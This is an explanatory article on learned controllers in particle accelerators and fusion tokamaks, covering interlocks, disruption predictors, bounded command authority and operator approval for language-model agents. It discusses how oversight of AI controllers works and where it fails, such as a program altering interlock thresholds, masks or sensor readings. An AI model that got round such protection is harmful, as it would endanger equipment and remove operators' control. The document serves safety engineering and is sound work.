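# Learned controllers in particle accelerators and fusion machines: protection, handover and operator oversight

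## How accelerators and fusion machines are controlled

Particle accelerators and experimental fusion machines run under a mixture of automatic and human control. Since about 2020, several laboratories have given part of that control to learned controllers, programs whose rule for choosing commands is learned from data or simulation rather than written by an engineer. Some set the magnets that steer a particle beam, and others drive the coils and heating that hold a hot plasma in place. Because the machines already had control rooms, decades of conventional automation and separate equipment for emergency stops, they are a good place to study how people can oversee AI that acts on physical equipment, sometimes faster than anyone can react.

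### Accelerators and beam loss

An accelerator brings charged particles, such as protons or electrons, to high energy and delivers them to an experiment or a target. In a synchrotron, one set of magnets bends the beam around a ring, another focuses it, and small corrector magnets trim its path. Radio-frequency cavities accelerate the particles with electric fields. Much of the daily work is tuning, or finding currents for hundreds or thousands of these elements so that the beam arrives in the right place with the right size and intensity. The right currents also keep changing. Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, lists ground motion, ripple in the power supplies and temperature drift among the causes.

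Operators worry mostly about beam loss, when particles leave their path and hit the machine. Small losses are routine, but a large one can damage vacuum parts, make the surroundings radioactive, or warm a superconducting magnet until it stops superconducting. The extreme case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring at CERN near Geneva. Schmidt (2016), in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines*, works through an example in which a beam holding 500 megajoules jumps sideways by 1.7σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the beam's width. If a collimator, a block that trims the beam's edge, stands 4σ from the centre, it absorbs 35 megajoules and explodes. At 6σ it absorbs less than 0.1 megajoules. The harm therefore depends heavily on how other devices are set, not only on the fault itself.

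The LHC stores about a hundred times more beam energy than earlier accelerators did. At most machines, a wrong setting is more likely to waste time than to damage equipment. The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, keeps electrons circulating so that they emit X-rays for experiments at stations called beamlines. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026), the facility runs dozens of experiments at once on more than 40 beamlines, and any interruption of the beam typically means losing at least 30 minutes, and potentially several hours.

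### Tokamaks, disruptions and vertical displacement

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped fusion machine. It heats a gas until the electrons separate from the nuclei, forming a plasma, and uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma off the walls. Coils around the vessel produce part of the field, and a large electric current through the plasma produces the rest. Today's tokamaks run in pulses, called discharges or shots. The devices that act on the plasma, called actuators, include the coils, beams of fast atoms, microwave sources and gas valves.

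The characteristic failure is a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. *Aligning Thermal and Current Quenches with a High Density Low-Z Injection* (2025) describes two phases. First the plasma loses its heat, and the power reaching the wall can rise to between 100 and 1,000 times its normal level. Then the current decays, more slowly. Artola, Redl and colleagues (2026), in *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events*, simulated two disruptions from JET, a large European tokamak in England. The heat loss lasted 0.5 milliseconds in the first and 2.7 in the second, and the current took 16 and 52 milliseconds, respectively, to decay. In the real machine, the second discharge, which held about ten times as much heat, melted armour at the top of the vessel and threw off visible droplets of beryllium.

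Both were vertical displacement events, in which the plasma column runs up or down into the wall. Artola and colleagues expect these to be the most damaging disruptions if nothing softens them, because the heat follows the magnetic field into narrow patches of wall instead of radiating over all of it. The cause is a design choice. A plasma with a tall cross-section holds its heat better, but the field that stretches it also makes its height unstable, and a small displacement z₀ grows exponentially:

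z(t) = z₀ · e^(γt)

Here γ is the growth rate, and the displacement doubles every (ln 2)/γ. In *Praxist* (2026), a simulation resembling the British tokamak MAST-U gives γ between 417 and 470 per second, within the range measured on the real machine. The displacement therefore doubles about every 1.5 milliseconds. If the growth stayed exponential at that rate, a one-millimetre drift would reach five centimetres in under nine milliseconds.

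Disruption rates vary a lot. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 discharges (38%) disrupted during one period on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak that the Chinese company ENN runs. Vertical displacement accounted for 77% of these disruptions. The period included several kinds of high-performance experiment, so the 38% rate shouldn't be taken as typical of tokamaks. At JET, better operating recipes brought the rate down from about 15% to below 4%, according to the same paper.

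### The layers of control

The lowest and fastest layer consists of loops that each control a single device. For example, a magnet's power supply must reach and hold a particular current, called its set point. A feedback loop measures the error, which is the difference between the actual current and the set point, and corrects it. The most common rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Feedforward control uses a model to act before an error appears. Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* that Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory near Chicago, combines feedback and feedforward control with manual adjustment.

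Software for the whole machine sits above these loops. Fermilab's accelerator control system manages more than 500,000 devices, set points and readbacks. Many laboratories build their systems with a toolkit called EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System. In EPICS, servers called input/output controllers connect to the hardware and exchange data over a network with programs in the control room. Each value has a name and is called a process variable. *Process Variables*, a help page from the British neutron source ISIS, gives the example IN:LARMOR:DAE:GOODUAH, which belongs to the instrument LARMOR; names for the accelerator begin with AC. The Advanced Light Source has more than 230,000 process variables. The names matter for oversight because a laboratory can use them to let a program read one value and forbid it to write to another.

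A tokamak's equivalent is the plasma control system, the real-time software that reads the sensors and commands the actuators during a discharge. It usually runs several loops at different speeds. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a controller at the TCV tokamak in Lausanne that updates coil currents and vertical position 10,000 times a second. A slower loop updates radial position 1,000 times a second, which leaves time for a fuller reconstruction of the plasma's shape that would take too long for vertical control.

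*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) divides the software of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, into three levels. The top level handles goals such as a target plasma pressure. The middle level translates requests into more specific ones and can reject a request for heating power that exceeds a configured limit. The bottom level computes the voltages and other commands sent to the hardware. DIII-D's machine learning framework sits at the top, so its requests pass through conventional software before reaching the hardware. The learned controller on EXL-50U works much lower, setting the voltage for the coil that controls the plasma's height, so there is less conventional software between its output and the plasma. But PID-type feedback already does this job on most tokamaks, so there is a familiar controller to fall back on.

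*Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes Fermilab's operators as first responders who answer alarms, diagnose faults, tune the beam and call in an expert when they can't make a repair themselves. Miceli and colleagues add that when conditions drift outside the range a controller can handle, an expert has to come to the control room, scan the beam and work out new settings. Learned tuning programs mostly target this slow, skilled and repetitive work.

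Protection is separate from all these layers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) distinguishes machine protection, which prevents damage to equipment, from personnel safety, which keeps people away from hazards, and both from ordinary control. At the LHC's ATLAS detector, for example, the control system brings equipment into the state needed for taking data, and a dedicated safety system can override the control system when a hazardous condition appears. Protection systems rely on interlocks, which are fixed rules that block or stop operation when a stated condition fails, and the resulting shutdown is called a trip. An interlock responds in the same way whether an operator or a neural network caused the condition to fail.

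### From microseconds to minutes

The shortest times belong to protection equipment. *PIP-II Project Progress and Challenges* (2026) sets the target for Fermilab's new linear accelerator, and Warner (2022), in *Experience With Machine Protection Systems At PIP2IT*, reports that a test accelerator met it. For the LHC, *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020) adds up the delays between a confirmed fault and the removal of both beams. The cycle times of DIII-D's learned systems come from Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*

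| What happens | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fermilab test accelerator stops its beam after detecting a large loss | under 10 microseconds | Warner |
| One control step for vertical position on EXL-50U | 0.1 milliseconds | Xing and colleagues |
| Both LHC beams are certain to be out after a confirmed fault | 0.278 milliseconds | *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* |
| LHC beam moves by 1σ after a critical magnet supply fails | about 0.7 milliseconds | Schmidt |
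| Vertical displacement doubles in a MAST-U-like simulation | about 1.5 milliseconds | *Praxist* |
| One cycle of a learned predictor or controller on DIII-D | 2 to 50 milliseconds | Chen and colleagues |
| Temperature and density profiles change in DIII-D | over 100 milliseconds | Chen and colleagues |
| A person notices a problem and acts | seconds, as an order of magnitude | |
| LHC beams climb to full energy | about 20 minutes | Schmidt |
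| The Advanced Light Source recovers from an interruption | 30 minutes or more | Hellert and colleagues |

Nobody can approve individual commands in a loop that runs every 0.1 milliseconds. Even with an early warning, a person may not have time to act. The Register (2020) reported on a disruption predictor that gave 250 milliseconds of warning, and judged that its output would probably have to feed an automatic system rather than a person. Human oversight of fast loops therefore has to consist of what people set beforehand and what they review afterwards.

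Slower faults leave more time for people to respond. *Integration and Conventional Systems at STAR* describes interlocks on a particle detector that act at once for some conditions, but for others first issue a warning and act only if nobody corrects the problem within a set time. Accelerator tuning is often slow enough for an operator to watch every step, so the sensible form of oversight depends on the task at least as much as on the kind of AI.

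### Four kinds of learned system

A predictor turns measurements into a forecast, which other software must then convert into a command. That software is often a simple threshold, which an engineer can read and change even if the network that makes the forecast is opaque. Chen and colleagues note that networks at DIII-D can forecast bursts at the plasma's edge about 8 milliseconds ahead, barely in time to use the coils that suppress them.

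A reinforcement-learning policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in measurements and issues commands. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. A policy is frozen if its parameters stay fixed during use. Engineers can then test the same function that will later run on the machine, although they can't tell from the parameters why it issues a given command.

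An optimiser searches for good settings on a single occasion by trying one, measuring the result and choosing the next. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The older Nelder–Mead method does not fit a model and serves mainly as a point of comparison here. Anzalone distinguishes optimisers from policies on the grounds that an optimiser must query the machine again for each new task, while a trained policy computes a response to whatever state it encounters. The policy is therefore much faster in use, but it must be trained first.

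The fourth kind is the language-model agent, a program built around the kind of model that powers chatbots. It takes a request in ordinary words, makes a plan, then writes and runs scripts that read or change process variables. At the Advanced Light Source, Hellert and colleagues used one to prepare a measurement in a few minutes, where manual scripting would typically take several hours. Because the scripts are text and need not run immediately, a person can inspect them first. The laboratory requires operator approval, a person's explicit permission, before the agent writes to the control system.

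### Training in simulation

The EXL-50U policy shows how simple the ingredients of reinforcement learning can be. At each step of a simulated discharge the policy receives the plasma's vertical displacement Z and chooses a coil voltage between −180 and +180 volts. The reward is

r_t = |Z_(t−1)| − |Z_t|

which is positive when the plasma has moved closer to the midplane and negative when it has moved away. The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for less. An attempt ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the plasma strays five centimetres. Xing and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, which means at least 200 attempts. Presumably many of the early ones went badly. In a simulator that costs some computing time, whereas on the tokamak each could have ended in a disruption.

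Facilities rarely allow free trial and error, mainly because one dangerous action may do irreversible damage. Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward for dangerous behaviour, but the program learns from the penalty only after the behaviour has happened. The other reason is that reinforcement learning can need millions of steps, as Anzalone notes, and every step on a real accelerator uses beam time that experimenters want.

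The same survey collects some exceptions. At CERN's AWAKE experiment, a program learned to correct the beam's path with eleven adjustable settings in about 350 steps, or half an hour of beam time. At FERMI, a free-electron laser near Trieste, another program learned on the machine itself, adjusting at most five settings. At KARA, a storage ring in Karlsruhe, small networks learned from scratch to damp oscillations of the beam by adjusting the signal to one kicker, a device that gives the beam quick sideways pushes. In all three cases the program had few things to adjust, which keeps both the search and the possible mistakes small.

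Elsewhere, training happens in a physics simulator or, where no good one exists, in a model fitted to the machine's past data. Either way, a simulator-to-machine gap remains, because the model is never exact and the real machine keeps drifting after training ends. A common remedy is domain randomisation, where designers vary magnet strengths, beam properties or noise between simulated attempts so that the policy can't rely on a single version of the machine. It works best for the variations the designers included.

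## Interlocks: what machine protection can and cannot stop

A machine protection system uses sensors, decision logic and stopping devices to bring the machine to a safe state before a fault can damage it, and it works separately from the ordinary controls. An alarm, by contrast, only alerts an operator, who then has to respond. A protection system also responds to what the beam, plasma or equipment is doing, unlike a clamp, which is a minimum and maximum that control software applies to a command before sending it.

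Personnel safety has its own equipment. Schmidt describes a strict separation at the LHC between the interlocks that protect the machine and those that protect people. The one deliberate link is that the access system can also trigger removal of the beam. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, calls machine protection "investment protection". According to *Challenges for application of IEC61508 to systems for investment protection* (2021), ITER holds these functions to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, although they protect equipment and not people.

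### How the LHC removes its beam

The LHC's superconducting magnets hold about 10 gigajoules, in addition to the 500 megajoules in the beam of Schmidt's example. *Machine Protection* (2016) explains that the magnets' interlocks must therefore work long before any beam enters.

More than 3,600 beam loss monitors around the ring detect lost protons indirectly, by measuring the secondary particles the protons produce when they hit something. Engineers use simulations and deliberate loss tests to work out how much heat a given signal implies. According to Sakharov, the electronics add up each signal over 12 time windows, from 40 microseconds to 84 seconds, because a brief intense loss and a weak persistent one can both do harm. In the original design, each window has a separate threshold for each of 32 ranges of beam energy, which makes 384 thresholds per monitor and more than a million around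 the ring.

When a signal passes its threshold, the monitoring system's output to the beam interlock system changes from true to false. The magnet, radio-frequency, vacuum and collimator systems have similar outputs, as do the experiments and the beam dump itself. Sixteen beam interlock controllers collect these values, although *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) counts 17. They combine them into a single permit:

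beam permit = c₁ AND c₂ AND … AND cₙ

While every required condition c holds, a continuous signal of about 10 megahertz travels around the ring in optical loops. If any condition fails, the controller connected to it interrupts the signal, which triggers the dump system to remove the beam. A cut cable also interrupts the signal, so a broken connection stops the machine instead of leaving it unprotected.

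Kicker magnets then push the beam out of the ring towards an absorbing block. They must wait for a short gap in the stream of particles, or their rising field would spray part of the beam into the machine. The whole delay is at most just under 0.3 milliseconds, or about three turns of the ring. It covers the signal's journey, the wait for the gap and one turn to empty the ring, as *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* explains. CERN built its own electronics because it found no industrial product that could react this fast over such distances, according to *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017). After a dump, many systems send in the data they recorded before it so that people can look for the cause.

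The permit also controls whether beam can enter the LHC. According to *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016), the LHC has no injection permit without a beam permit, and without an injection permit the SPS, the smaller ring that feeds the LHC, can't release its beam. A request to inject would then have no effect, whether it came from an operator or a learned controller.

Protection is not equally strict at all times. During setup with a weak beam, operators may mask selected interlocks, which means that the system ignores them. A separate system distributes the beam's energy and intensity, and the full set of interlocks returns automatically once the beam becomes strong enough to do damage. Nor is three turns always fast enough. Active protection works only if

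t(detection) + t(transmission) + t(dump) < t(damage)

For anything faster, the LHC depends on collimators and absorbers that are already in the beam's way.

### ITER's central interlock system

ITER's design separates the plasma control system from the interlocks. Each subsystem, such as a heating source or a magnet supply, has local protection that keeps it within its own limits whatever command it receives. The central interlock system handles what local protection would miss, mainly combinations of states that are dangerous even though every subsystem is within its limits. When one subsystem reports a fault, the central system triggers the necessary actions through the interlocks of the others.

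ITER's interlock hardware depends on how fast the response must be. Functions that can take about 300 milliseconds or more run on programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers common in factories. Faster functions run on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure for one task. ITER's *Control systems* places a plasma protection module in this faster layer to handle events such as a heating system stopping or a trigger for disruption mitigation. *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (García Siguero, 2026) describes two redundant controllers there, either of which can act alone. A third set of interlocks has no central coordinator and uses hardwired loops to connect sensors directly to the equipment that drains energy from the superconducting coils.

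Operators in ITER's control room will be able to override and reset central interlock functions. They need to do this when, for example, a sensor fails, but it means the protection still depends partly on human judgement.

### Why the controller need not be trusted

The equation for the LHC's beam permit does not include who issued a command. A laboratory can therefore let an unproven program adjust magnets if it shows that the protection works against the harm in question, which is easier than proving that the program will always choose well. Developers of language-model agents for accelerators rely on the same reasoning when they leave the lower protection layers in place.

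Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze (2026), in *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems*, describe an architecture from their company, Transmutex, that is built on this principle. A safety layer with fixed rules has sole authority to enforce limits. The learned model works much more slowly than the machine can react. Software simulates each action the model proposes, and no action reaches the plant unless the safety layer approves it. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the division of authority is the same as at the LHC.

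This argument holds only if the interlock is truly separate from the controller. If a program can change a threshold, set a mask or alter a reading that an interlock uses, the protection depends on that program. A shared sensor is a subtler problem, because a drifting measurement could mislead the controller and keep the interlock from detecting the result. An undetected fault inside the interlock system would be worse still, because it could remove protection against many hazards at once. Sakharov explains that this is why the LHC has duplicate signal paths and why staff test the critical paths through to beam extraction before running with beam.

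### Where the argument runs out

Interlocks can only cover hazards that someone has thought of and sized correctly. On 19 September 2008, during tests of the LHC's magnets, an electrical fault caused an arc that wrecked equipment and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow of helium was well above the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. CERN then revised both the scenario and the protection. No learned program was involved, but learned programs could make this weakness more serious, because operators tend to return to familiar settings, while an optimiser may try combinations that nobody has used and no analyst has examined.

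Damage can also build up even when every stop works as designed. The Spallation Neutron Source (SNS) in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, fires protons into liquid mercury 60 times a second to produce neutrons. Its engineers originally required the protection system to shut off a faulty beam within 30 microseconds, and *Protection of Accelerator Hardware* (2016) reports that it takes 10 to 25. Still, *Uncertainty aware anomaly detection to predict errant beam pulses* (Blokland, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2021) found clear correlations between beam loss and the gradual degradation of the superconducting section. After one loss in July 2021, recovery took about an hour and operators had to run cavities at lower fields. The laboratory also developed a dedicated system to stop the beam within 6 microseconds. This reduces the harm from each beam loss, but someone still has to track how many losses occur.

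Learned controllers probably fail most often by choosing settings that are permitted but bad. For example, a beam that passes cleanly through every magnet but misses the experiment's sample does not trigger an interlock. Sakharov represents useful operation as a region inside permitted operation, which lies inside the safe region. Interlocks keep the machine within the outer boundaries but do not help find the useful region, so a program could waste a night of beam time without approaching a threshold.

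If a controller keeps tripping the machine, the laboratory loses beam time even when protection works every time. In the SNS data for March 2021, about five trips a day involved beam loss in the superconducting section. Each stopped the beam for around 9 seconds, and returning to full power took another 30. An operator had to restart the machine by hand, and so had a chance to spot a pattern. A different fault cut a pulse short about 200 times a day, but the beam could restart automatically after as few as four pulses. These interruptions were indistinguishable from noise in the power measurement, and the laboratory did not include them in its performance metrics. A learned controller that added a few dozen more might go unnoticed unless someone recorded which program was in command at each trip. Frequent trips also create pressure to loosen the thresholds, but Sakharov recommends better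 diagnostics and signal checks instead.

Protection is hardest when the shutdown itself can do damage. The LHC can send its beam into an absorber block, but a tokamak has nowhere to send its plasma, whose own current helps to hold it in place. Ending a high-current discharge abruptly means causing a disruption. The usual emergency measure, massive gas injection, does so on purpose. The gas makes the plasma radiate its heat over the whole wall before it can strike one patch. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this method on the Chinese tokamak discussed earlier. The plasma's temperature collapsed about 5 milliseconds after the trigger, and its current began to collapse after about 13 milliseconds. Shutting down this way is better than an uncontrolled disruption but worse than a gentle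 ramp-down. García Siguero's termination system for ITER is configurable, presumably because no single response suits every plasma.

Even at an accelerator, stopping the beam can disturb the next pulse. The SNS cavity controllers adapt to each pulse, so after a shortened one they would supply too little power for the next full-length pulse, which would then lose beam. The current monitor therefore aborts the beam in this situation too, and its signal keeps the controllers from learning from the aborted pulse.

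### Disruption predictors, from JET to EXL-50U

A fixed interlock usually acts once something measurable has gone wrong. Laboratories have also trained programs to recognise trouble earlier and trigger protection. Such a predictor has less power than a learned controller because it can only request a stop. If it works alongside the existing interlocks, a missed event leaves the machine no worse protected than before. A false alarm, however, ends a good run, and on a tokamak it may inject gas into a healthy plasma.

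The best-known example is APODIS, the Advanced Predictor of Disruptions, at JET. It used seven signals to classify the plasma every 32 milliseconds as safe or heading for a disruption. Its classifiers were support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two sets of examples. Engineers trained them on discharges from when JET had a carbon wall, then used them unchanged after a metal wall replaced it. *Results of the JET real-time disruption predictor in the ITER-like wall campaigns* (Murari, 2013) reports excellent performance over the first 991 discharges. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) gives lower performance figures for 2013 and 2014. *Overview of disruption prediction at JET* shows no obvious benefit from training a new predictor on metal-wall data.

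| Predictor and test | Disruptions caught | False alarms | Warning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APODIS, first 991 metal-wall discharges | 98.36% | 0.92% | 426 ms on average | Murari |
| APODIS, 2013–2014 | 85.38% | 2.46% | 350 ms on average | *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* |
| New predictor trained on metal-wall data, 2013–2014 | 76.16% | 2.1% | 263 ms on average | *Overview of disruption prediction at JET* |
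| EXL-50U predictor, 160 discharges | 82.4% | 16.5% | at least 15 ms | Zhou and colleagues |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The newer JET predictor's 76.16% excludes alarms that came too late (10.51%) or too early (4.1%), as well as the 9.23% of disruptions it missed. Average warning times can also be misleading. The newer predictor's warnings averaged 263 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 276, so some were much shorter than the average, and JET needs about 30 milliseconds to take any mitigating action.

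It is not always clear which alarms are false. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) describes a hybrid detector that missed no disruptions but had as many false alarms as its purely learned version. Some of these alarms occurred close to real instabilities that did not end in a disruption, and counting them as correct detections lowered the false-alarm rate. Both ways of counting are defensible for a detector that only monitors the plasma. The problem gets worse when an alarm triggers gas injection, because nobody can observe what the plasma would have done without the gas.

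The 2026 system on EXL-50U connects a learned predictor to a gas valve. A neural network reads eight signals every millisecond, and the central control system compares its output with a threshold. The system was fast enough, with the delay from measurement to command exceeding one millisecond in only three of 10,000 timing measurements. In the online test, the network predicted 42 of 51 disruptions at least 15 milliseconds in advance, but it also flagged 18 of 109 discharges that did not disrupt.

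The false-alarm rate in earlier cross-validation was 7.2%, less than half the rate in the online test. Cross-validation mixed discharges from different periods, so the network was tested on examples much like those it had trained on. The online test used only later discharges, as any predictor in real operation must. There is less evidence about the gas itself. Zhou and colleagues report the plasma's response for only one discharge, which was not among the 160. In calibration, the valve delivered somewhat over 2 × 10²¹ particles, less than half its specified capacity.

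Researchers have taken similar approaches on other machines. Zhou and colleagues cite 2025 work on KSTAR, a South Korean tokamak, that combined real-time prediction with mitigation at plasma currents of around one million amperes. Arranz's *ITER RTF Disruption Predictor* describes a predictor for ITER that draws on the experience of the groups behind APODIS.

### Errant beam at the Spallation Neutron Source

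The events to be predicted at the SNS are much rarer. The machine fires about 5.2 million pulses a day, and only a handful lead to beam loss in the superconducting section. The idea is to recognise a warning sign in one pulse and withhold the next, which leaves about 17 milliseconds to act. For one fault, signs appeared 30 pulses, or half a second, ahead.

Blokland, Radaideh and Yucesan, in *Machine Learning to improve SNS Operations*, review early attempts to predict beam-loss trips. One model predicted 20 of 27 trips but raised 4,133 false alarms, about 200 for every correct prediction. A later model, which compares each pulse with a normal reference pulse, caught about half of the abnormal pulses and flagged 0.05% of good ones, the target false-alarm rate set by Blokland, Ramuhalli and colleagues. Each abort loses at least four pulses, so false alarms at that rate waste at least 0.2% of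 the beam.

That comes to about 2,600 false aborts a day in exchange for preventing two or three loss trips. Blokland and colleagues give a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.999 at this target, which would be right only if good and errant pulses were equally common. With five loss trips a day, the share is closer to one in a thousand. The false aborts would waste roughly 10,400 pulses a day, while preventing half of the ordinary loss trips would save about 6,000. The case for the predictor therefore depends on preventing the rarer long outages and lasting damage to cavities, whose effects are harder to estimate. Blokland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will know the actual benefit until the system is switched on.

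A single model also has to work for different beam settings. In *Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators*, Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2023) gave their model the settings as an extra input. It caught 33% of errant pulses at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the highest rate operators would accept. Across eight configurations, it caught between 21% and 40%. They had not tested it on gradual drift.

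The SNS has been careful about giving these models authority. *Online Machine Learning Version of the SNS Differential Beam Current Monitor* (Blokland, Brown and colleagues) describes a duplicate of the monitor that protects the superconducting section. Engineers can run and update the learned models on the duplicate without affecting the beam-abort function. In 2025, *Machine learning at the Spallation Neutron Source accelerator and target* (Kasparian, Rajput and colleagues) described continuing work to extend the predictor with more measurements and methods for updating it as the accelerator changes. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues), a review from the same year, notes that such predictors had run only on curated recordings or in short online studies.

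The Japanese collider SuperKEKB is at an earlier stage. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (2026) tests detectors on recordings of about 100 turns around each beam abort. These recordings contain almost no normal running, so they can't be used to measure a true false-alarm rate. The paper proposes a shadow mode, in which the detector would run continuously and log its alarms without triggering any action. It seems right to start this way with any predictor that will later be able to stop a machine.

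### What a false alarm costs

A predictor that catches most disruptions can also end good discharges, and a larger share of its alarms are false when disruptions are rare. Suppose a tokamak runs 1,000 discharges, of which 100 would disrupt, and a predictor detects 95% of disruptions but raises false alarms on 5% of good discharges. It catches 95 disruptions, misses 5 and ends 45 of the 900 good discharges, so about a third of its alarms are false. If better operation reduces the disruptions to 10 in 1,000, the same predictor catches nine or ten of them and ends about 50 good discharges, so about five out of six alarms are false.

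Let B be the harm avoided by softening one disruption, and C the harm done by ending one good discharge. In the first case, the predictor is worth having if 95B > 45C, so B need only exceed about half of C. In the second, B must be more than five times C.

On a small research machine, a missed disruption and a false alarm both do limited harm, because the plasma holds relatively little energy and the team can usually repeat a lost discharge. Researchers may even want to run close to a disruption to study it, and a cautious predictor would interrupt those experiments. At that scale, flagging one good discharge in six may be tolerable.

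A missed disruption can do much more damage in a larger machine. According to *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques*, ITER requires that fewer than 5% of pulses disrupt at its maximum current of 15 million amperes. In JET's tests of the baseline scenario planned for ITER, the disruption rate reached 80%, and in another scenario it was about 20%. Even at ITER's limit, 1,000 pulses would include up to 50 disruptions, and a predictor that detects 95% of them would miss two or three.

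False alarms would also be a serious problem for a power plant, since each could interrupt the electricity supply and put the wall through a deliberate disruption. A more sensitive predictor would miss fewer disruptions but raise more false alarms. Continuous operation makes the standard stricter, because a predictor that checks the plasma every millisecond makes about 32 billion checks a year. A limit of one false alarm a year would allow an error in only about 3 of every 100 billion checks.

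One way to ease the trade-off is to start with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. Zhou and colleagues describe a system on the Chinese tokamak J-TEXT that closes the valve feeding gas to the plasma when it predicts a density-limit disruption, with about 40 milliseconds of warning on average. If the alarm is false, the plasma receives less gas for a while. *PHAD*, developed with JET data, uses separate predictors for avoidance, prevention and mitigation. Their alarms come in sequence, so a control system could first try to avoid the disruption and keep massive gas injection for the last few tens of milliseconds.

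## Limits on what a learned controller may command

An interlock usually acts only after a bad command has had some effect. A laboratory can also restrict the commands by deciding in advance which actuators a learned controller may use, how far and how fast it may move them, and for which goals. A controller under such limits has bounded authority. The limits are normally implemented in ordinary control software, so they are weaker protection than an independent interlock, but they apply before a command reaches the machine.

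The bounds can be very tight. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) describes an experiment on the DIII-D tokamak against tearing modes, instabilities in which the magnetic field inside the plasma breaks and reconnects, letting heat leak out and sometimes causing a disruption. The team held every actuator constant except the aim of the microwave heating. The learned controller could still aim the microwaves badly, but it could not add power, change the plasma's shape or let in gas. In another experiment, also on DIII-D, a reinforcement-learning policy commanded both the microwaves and the beams of fast atoms. Both experiments used PACMAN, DIII-D's framework for learned control.

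### How a request reaches the tokamak

Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built PACMAN (Prediction And Control using Machine Learning) because most earlier learned controllers were stand-alone demonstrations. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026) reports that installing the first model took months and the second a couple of days. In Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), Egemen Kolemen of Princeton says that users can add a model, swap one out or run several "without touching the rest of the system". Shared limits matter more when new models arrive this quickly, because nobody is likely to build new safeguards for each one.

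*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* compares the three levels of DIII-D's control software, with PACMAN at the top, to the people in a control room. Experimenters ask for a particular plasma, physics operators may reply that it can't be achieved, and engineers run the equipment. The middle level of the software can also reject PACMAN's requests. The tearing-mode controller specifies a target inside the plasma rather than a mirror angle, and lower-level programs calculate the path of the microwaves and steer the mirror. However, DIII-D does not enforce this division, and some of its algorithms span two levels. Anyone who relies on a lower level to reject a bad request needs to check that it can do so for the actuator involved.

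Inside PACMAN, data passes through four blocks in a fixed order. The input block collects measurements, the model block runs the networks, the controller block turns their results into requests, and the output block checks the requests and sends them down a level. Models can't exchange data with each other, so none has to wait for another, and they could run in parallel in future. Controllers can't exchange data with each other either, so designers must package two controllers as one if they need to coordinate. These restrictions should also make a bad command easier to trace, since it can only have come by one route.

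The input block's error checks depend on the data source. The program that reconstructs the plasma's shape reports whether its calculation converged. A temperature has to be above zero, and an old timestamp may mean that a sensor has stopped updating. Models usually do not run without correct input, and a controller computes no command if any of its inputs, including a model's output, has an error. After the discharge, operators can see which measurement failed and fix it before the next discharge.

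These checks catch measurements that are missing, old or impossible, but a plausible wrong value can pass. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested this kind of error in a simulated ITER-sized tokamak by adding an offset to the reading of the plasma's stored energy before passing it to a policy. The policy responded to the false reading as a feedback controller should, but the closer it brings that reading to the target, the further it moves the true energy away. Every command could stay within its permitted range while this happens. Detecting the error would take a second measurement or a model that predicts the first.

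PACMAN's output block first checks for conflicts between controllers, then clamps gas-valve voltages, beam power, microwave power, mirror angles and the currents in some of the coils. Many of these limits already exist at lower levels, and PACMAN's designers repeated them deliberately. According to Nuclear News, users set the minimums and maximums, so the protection depends on them choosing sensible values.

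### Two controllers and one set of beams

Suppose one controller requests 6 megawatts (MW) of beam power to maintain the plasma's pressure, while another requests 3 MW to calm waves driven by the beams' fast particles. Both are within a clamp of, say, 0 to 10 MW. gHale writes that PACMAN's output block "resolves conflicts", but in the published design it does so by sending no command and informing the operators.

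The beams' response then depends on the lower-level software. If it holds the last accepted value, perhaps 5 MW, the plasma continues much as before, although the power matches neither controller's request. If it returns to a value programmed before the discharge, the power may jump. If it treats the absence of a command as zero, a 3 MW disagreement between the controllers shuts off all beam heating. The rule "send nothing" is therefore incomplete until one of these responses is specified.

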